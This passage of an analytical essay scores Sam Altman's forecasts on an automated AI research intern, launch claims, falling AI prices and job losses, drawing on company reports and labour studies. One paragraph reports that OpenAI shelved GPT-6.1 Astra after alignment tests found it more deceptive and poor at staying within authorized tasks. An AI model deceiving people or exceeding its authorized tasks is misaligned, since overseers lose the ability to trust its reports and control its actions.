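The prediction is not due until December 31, 2027. The AI models that might control such robots are improving quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. He thinks robotics is quickly giving way to general AI models with enough computing power. He may be right about the direction, but a benchmark score can't show whether a robot could clear a stranger's kitchen table without breaking anything.

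Altman also wrote that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off". That one cannot be scored, because he gave no date.

### The research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman replaced the question of when AGI would arrive with a goal for OpenAI. The company would aim to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and define what that meant, rather than find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes an earlier step, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Altman called these goals and wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail", so missing one would be weaker evidence of poor judgment than a failed forecast.

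On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

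The definition also sounds easier than some earlier accounts of the goal. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. That system would be much more independent than an intern who works "under human direction", but a secondhand account on a minor website is weak evidence that OpenAI made the goal easier.

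OpenAI also used AI for much of the grading. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

In November the company published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), with estimates of how often agents finished tasks without help.

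| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates roughly doubled or better in seven months, but improvements in the models may not explain the whole increase. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they gave agents during that time, and people who learn what an agent is good at will give it more of that work. Success depends heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

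OpenAI's headline figures stop at eight hours, while its definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days. Suppose a three-day task has three day-long pieces, and an agent finishes each piece unaided 35% of the time. If the pieces were independent, the agent would finish the whole task about 4% of the time (0.35³). The actual rate is probably higher, because an agent that finishes one part of a project is more likely to finish the next. Even so, the difficulty of finishing longer tasks unaided may explain why OpenAI's definition includes human direction.

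METR's results are more favorable. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks. Unlike much real research, those tasks have answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is enormous. He compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time and found that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied. The ratio is uncertain because he had to estimate METR's side of it from a different index of AI capability. But he is right that agents do much worse on the jobs researchers actually give them than on METR's tasks.

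OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, though, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

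The intern goal is best scored as partly met. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's agents can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. For tasks that take a few days, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account.

Altman's deadline for the automated researcher has not yet passed, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about his prediction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to pass a more ambitious milestone in 2027, before that deadline. It would be so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They rely heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and it measured progress on clearly defined tasks, so the speedup may not carry over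 to the rest of research.

Models do less well on tests of research judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether AI can automate AI research yet, and its early answer was no (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). A system that runs experiments well but can't tell which ones are worth running could do good work as a research intern but would do poorly as a researcher.

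OpenAI might also choose to go slower. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI could also change what counts as meeting the target. In 2025 Altman spoke of a "true" automated researcher, which Harvey took to mean one that handles whole projects autonomously. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing a researcher that would "work under human supervision". If the company doesn't say before March 2028 how much supervision is allowed, it will again be able to decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

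### Claims at launch

Altman's claims about new products are more about the present than the future, but they show how far his confidence can be trusted over a few days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. A faulty switching system then sent questions to the wrong version of the model, and many users wanted the older GPT-4o back. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, and Altman admitted that the company had botched parts of the rollout. That October, he told Wired that the mood had been bad at launch but was now great, and pointed to scientists who were finding the model useful in their work.

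Altman was partly right about the scientists, as OpenAI's case studies later showed. But OpenAI warned in the same document that GPT-5 could make up citations and plausible-looking proofs, which is a serious fault in an expert. His claim that using GPT-5 was "like talking to" an expert can't be scored, because it describes an impression, but it was a badly misleading guide to the work GPT-5 could do by itself. Two months after the launch, no agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested could match a professional on more than one freelance project in forty.

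The pitch for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went further and promised the first model to invent things that matter. Scoring that claim depends on what counts as mattering, and "first" is doubtful because OpenAI had already credited GPT-5 with helping to produce new results. The mathematical results OpenAI published that October came from an internal model, so they don't show what the version of Astra sold to customers could do. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

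Less than four weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. The decision counts against the theory that OpenAI will say or ship anything to keep up excitement, since the company gave up a launch.

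Altman was more candid when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. He called its intelligence "extraordinary" but said on launch day that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz found that most users' feedback was negative, mostly for the reason Altman had given: the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted.

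## What AI would cost and what it would do to jobs

In "Three Observations", posted in February 2025, Altman claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He said the effects would be significant if these observations continued to hold, so they also work as forecasts.

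### Intelligence, money and value

If intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $1 million to $10 million adds as much as going from $10 million to $100 million. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to run AI benchmarks, cites earlier research in which scores rose with the logarithm of the computing power a model used to answer, then flattened near the top of the test. That gives the pattern some support, but the claim cannot be scored because a test score isn't the same as intelligence and "roughly" is too imprecise.

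If intelligence (*I*) is the base-10 logarithm of resources (*R*), each new unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. Altman's case for spending that much depends on his claim that value (*V*) grows super-exponentially with intelligence. If value grew only exponentially, as *V* = 10^(*kI*), it would equal *R*^*k*. Ten times the money would then bring ten times the value with *k* = 1, but only about three times with *k* = ½. Super-exponential growth eventually exceeds *R*^*k* for every *k*, so at some point each extra dollar returns more than the one before. Altman therefore saw no reason for investment to stop growing.

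Altman's claim that socioeconomic value grows super-exponentially with intelligence cannot be scored, because the result depends on the scale for intelligence and there is no agreed one. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 and are worth $10, $10,000 and $1 billion. Their value grows faster than exponentially with their score. If the same models are scored 1, 4 and 9 instead, their value fits an ordinary exponential, 10 to the power of the score. Altman could fix the scale by defining intelligence as the logarithm of resources, but that would make his first claim true by definition, and he would still need a measure of socioeconomic value.

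### The 150-fold price cut

The claim about cost is much easier to test. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Altman wrote, as an example, that "the price per token dropped about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

OpenAI's list prices don't show that. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. The last column below assumes that 80% of a customer's tokens are input.

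| Model and date of price | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cheaper than GPT-4 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 9 times |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 150 times |

Altman's figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Its input tokens cost 1/200 as much as GPT-4's, and its output tokens 1/100 as much. With 80% input tokens, GPT-4 costs exactly 150 times as much as mini ($36 against $0.24). Altman probably had mini in mind but said GPT-4o. Mini didn't quite match GPT-4 on every test, though. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, OpenAI reported 82% for mini and 86.4% for GPT-4.

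The example also doesn't match the rule it is meant to illustrate. A 150-fold fall over 16 months is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold, a year. Based on GPT-4o's launch price, the fall was only about fourfold a year, though that understates the progress because GPT-4o was better than GPT-4.

### Prices at a fixed ability

A proper test tracks the lowest price of a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI did this on six benchmarks and found that the price of matching an earlier model's score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. By these figures Altman was cautious, although the fastest drops were recent and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

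Epoch AI compared prices per token, which flatters newer models. Many of them "reason" by writing long stretches of working before they answer, so a cheap token may buy less of an answer. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted an equation to the results:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*

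*t* is time in years, and the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to get. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. For their main estimate, they dropped any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it.

They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they included every model, the fall was slower by almost half. The fall also varied with difficulty. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The estimates for software engineering are much less certain because they are based on just 21 prices, compared with 138 prices for 93 models in science.

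Altman's claim was partly right. He gave a single rate for "a given level of AI", a tenfold fall in cost each year, but costs fell faster than that for the hardest work and far more slowly for the easiest. As a rough average, tenfold is at the top of the best available range. The data for that range end nine months after his post, so they can't show whether the pace held through 2026.

Altman soon went further. At a bank-regulation conference on July 22, 2025, he said OpenAI had cut the cost of each "unit of intelligence" by more than tenfold a year for five years and looked set to do so for five more, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). A tenfold cut every year for five years is a 100,000-fold fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in June 2020 and the cheapest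 model of any kind through early 2026 at $0.01 for input, which is a 6,000-fold fall. Altman can only reach 100,000 by counting better answers as extra units of intelligence, and he didn't define the unit. His forecast for the next five years can't be scored until July 2030. Even a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had warned in 2024 that the decline might slow.

In "Three Observations" Altman also wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everybody had in 2025. If the price of AI fell tenfold every year for ten years, AI would become ten billion times cheaper. That is slightly more than the number of people on Earth, which may be where he got the idea. If the price fell fivefold a year, AI would become about ten million times cheaper, enough for one person to command the capacity of a large city. Like his claim about data centers in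 2028, the prediction cannot be scored because it lacks a unit of measurement.

### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

Customers' total spending equals the price per token times the tokens per task times the number of tasks. If the price per token falls by 90% but an agent uses 30 times as many tokens, each task costs three times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. So a company that always buys the best model may never see its bill fall.

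Altman correctly predicted that lower prices would "lead to much more use", but not all customers have been happy about it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that Uber's technology chief used up the company's 2026 IT budget on AI, and that its chief operating officer said weeks later that the costs were getting "harder to justify".

In June 2025 Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". This can't be scored because he gave no date. At the July conference he said that an app that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 would "maybe" cost $0.10 in 2030. That forecast isn't due yet. A million-fold fall over ten years requires the cost to fall only about fourfold a year. But tokens aren't the only cost of a working app, since somebody has to decide what it should do and check that it does it.

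### Customer support

If AI can do a task for less than a worker's wage, employers have a reason to replace the worker. Altman told The Atlantic in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", but gave no number or date. At the July 2025 conference, an economist from Deutsche Bank asked him which jobs he expected to go. Altman said some areas would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. He said a caller to an AI support line reaches "a super smart, capable person" that "does not make mistakes".

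The last remark was false, since OpenAI warned later that year that GPT-5 could produce made-up information. The prediction about jobs has a clear threshold but no deadline, so it cannot be scored. If Altman meant that the jobs had already disappeared by July 2025, he was wrong.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At that pace, the industry would take about 35 years to halve. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which fits Altman's account but doesn't prove it. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who moved on found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

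The Philippines, a center of the industry, is still adding workers. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, from The Straits Times (2026), gives the local industry association's figure of about 60,000 new workers in 2025. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its count includes other outsourced office work as well as call centers. Some of the growth may also come from companies moving work out of richer countries. Even so, the hiring suggests that the industry is not "totally gone".

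### Tasks instead of jobs

In the September 2025 interview where he made his 2030 forecast, a reporter asked Altman what percentage of today's jobs would disappear. He preferred to talk about tasks, and said he could "easily imagine" AI doing "30, 40 percent of the tasks that happen in the economy today" in the "not very distant future", according to POLITICO Magazine's *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025).

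This prediction can't be scored, because he gave no date and said only that he could imagine it, which doesn't commit him to anything. He also didn't say how to count tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper enters 95 receipts in an hour and spends the other seven hours on one disputed invoice. If AI enters the receipts, it has done 99% of the tasks but an eighth of the work.

Altman had good reason to separate tasks from jobs, though. If AI takes over 40% of the hours in an occupation, employers need 40% fewer people if demand for its output stays the same, but as many as before if demand rises by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). So the effect on jobs depends on demand, and Altman thinks demand for some things is huge. He told the July conference that programmers were ten times more productive and that the world wanted a hundred or perhaps a thousand times more software.

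Job openings in software give his argument some support. Axios reported in May 2026 that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% in a year, while all openings were down 4.3%. But not every opening leads to a hire, and the figure doesn't separate senior engineers from beginners, who may be the ones losing out.

### "Delighted to be wrong"

On May 26, 2026, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He told the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong." He also said he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since ChatGPT's launch but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*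 (2026).

Altman conceded less than Axios reported when it summarized this as an admission that he had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs. He was talking about the pace of losses in one kind of work, and he said the risk "still may" come true. He also hadn't published a figure for how many entry-level jobs would be lost by 2026, so there is no earlier forecast to mark as missed.

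Altman explained this by saying that people care about dealing with people. He had let an AI answer his messages, labeled "this is Sam's AI", and then went back to answering some himself. But people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular. People don't generally feel that way about the junior analyst who formats a spreadsheet, so Altman's experience is weak evidence about the jobs he was discussing.

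### The evidence on young workers

The best evidence that entry-level workers have suffered comes from three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 paper, which used records from the American payroll company ADP, had put the relative decline at 13%.

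The 19% is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If peer employment was flat, the exposed group's employment fell 19%, but if peer employment grew 10%, the exposed group's fell only about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89).

Something other than AI may have caused the decline in these jobs. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. In the 2025 paper, the researchers still found the decline when they compared more and less exposed workers within the same companies, and when they left out technology firms. These checks weaken the case for another cause, but only an experiment could rule out every alternative, and nobody can run one on the labor market.

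Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for all young workers.

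The French result shows how Altman could be right about jobs "being eliminated" and still miss the harm. A company that wants fewer juniors can stop recruiting them without firing anyone. Its headcount barely changes for a year or two, but a graduate who would have got one of those jobs is just as badly off. This harm may not appear in unemployment figures either. Axios cited Stanford research that found unemployment since 2023 had risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI, but someone who has never had an office job isn't counted as an unemployed office worker.

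Altman was right that there had been no mass elimination of office jobs, but he conceded too much about young workers, at least in the United States. He said his intuitions about entry-level work were "just off", when they were probably right about the direction of change and wrong about its speed. The 13% estimate had been public for nine months when he spoke, and the 19% estimate came out three months later.

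### "So much inertia"

Altman made a similar admission about businesses in *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*, an interview with the podcaster David Senra released on August 23, 2026. He had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 arrived in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Instead, he found that "the economy just has so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

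Altman didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He also gave a second explanation, that the industry had failed to invent a product that changes how people use computers, and he called this "mostly a product failure". If habits are the obstacle, change will stay slow whatever OpenAI releases, but if the products are, one good release could speed it up suddenly.

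Altman's example of inertia was Blockbuster, the video-rental chain that people kept visiting after Netflix began mailing DVDs. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, about 12 years after Netflix started, so the comparison suggests that the disruption is only delayed.

In the same interview he predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses that we have ever seen". Governments count new businesses, but this prediction cannot be scored because he set no deadline, saying only that the boom was "about to" happen.

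### The share sale

The softer tone came at a convenient time. Two days after Altman spoke in Sydney, Claims Journal noted that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an initial public offering, possibly at a $1 trillion valuation. It filed in June. A company that wants to sell shares to the public and avoid political interference has an obvious reason to stop predicting mass unemployment. In Sydney, Altman cited no employment figures and criticized other AI companies' "jobs apocalypse" talk while Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was warning about exactly that.

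His defenders can reply that a forecaster should revise his view when the evidence changes, and that more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, the job losses he had feared were not showing up in overall employment. His tone had also changed less than the headlines suggested. In July 2025, ten months before the Sydney speech, he told a Federal Reserve audience that "no one knows what happens next", that he wanted a human doctor, and that the effect on work would look "somewhat like most of history".

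The August interview fits the share-sale theory badly. Hearing that the economy changes slowly reassures workers, but investors in a company that might be worth $1 trillion are counting on customers to change quickly. Two months after the filing, Altman told them he had been too optimistic about how quickly that would happen.
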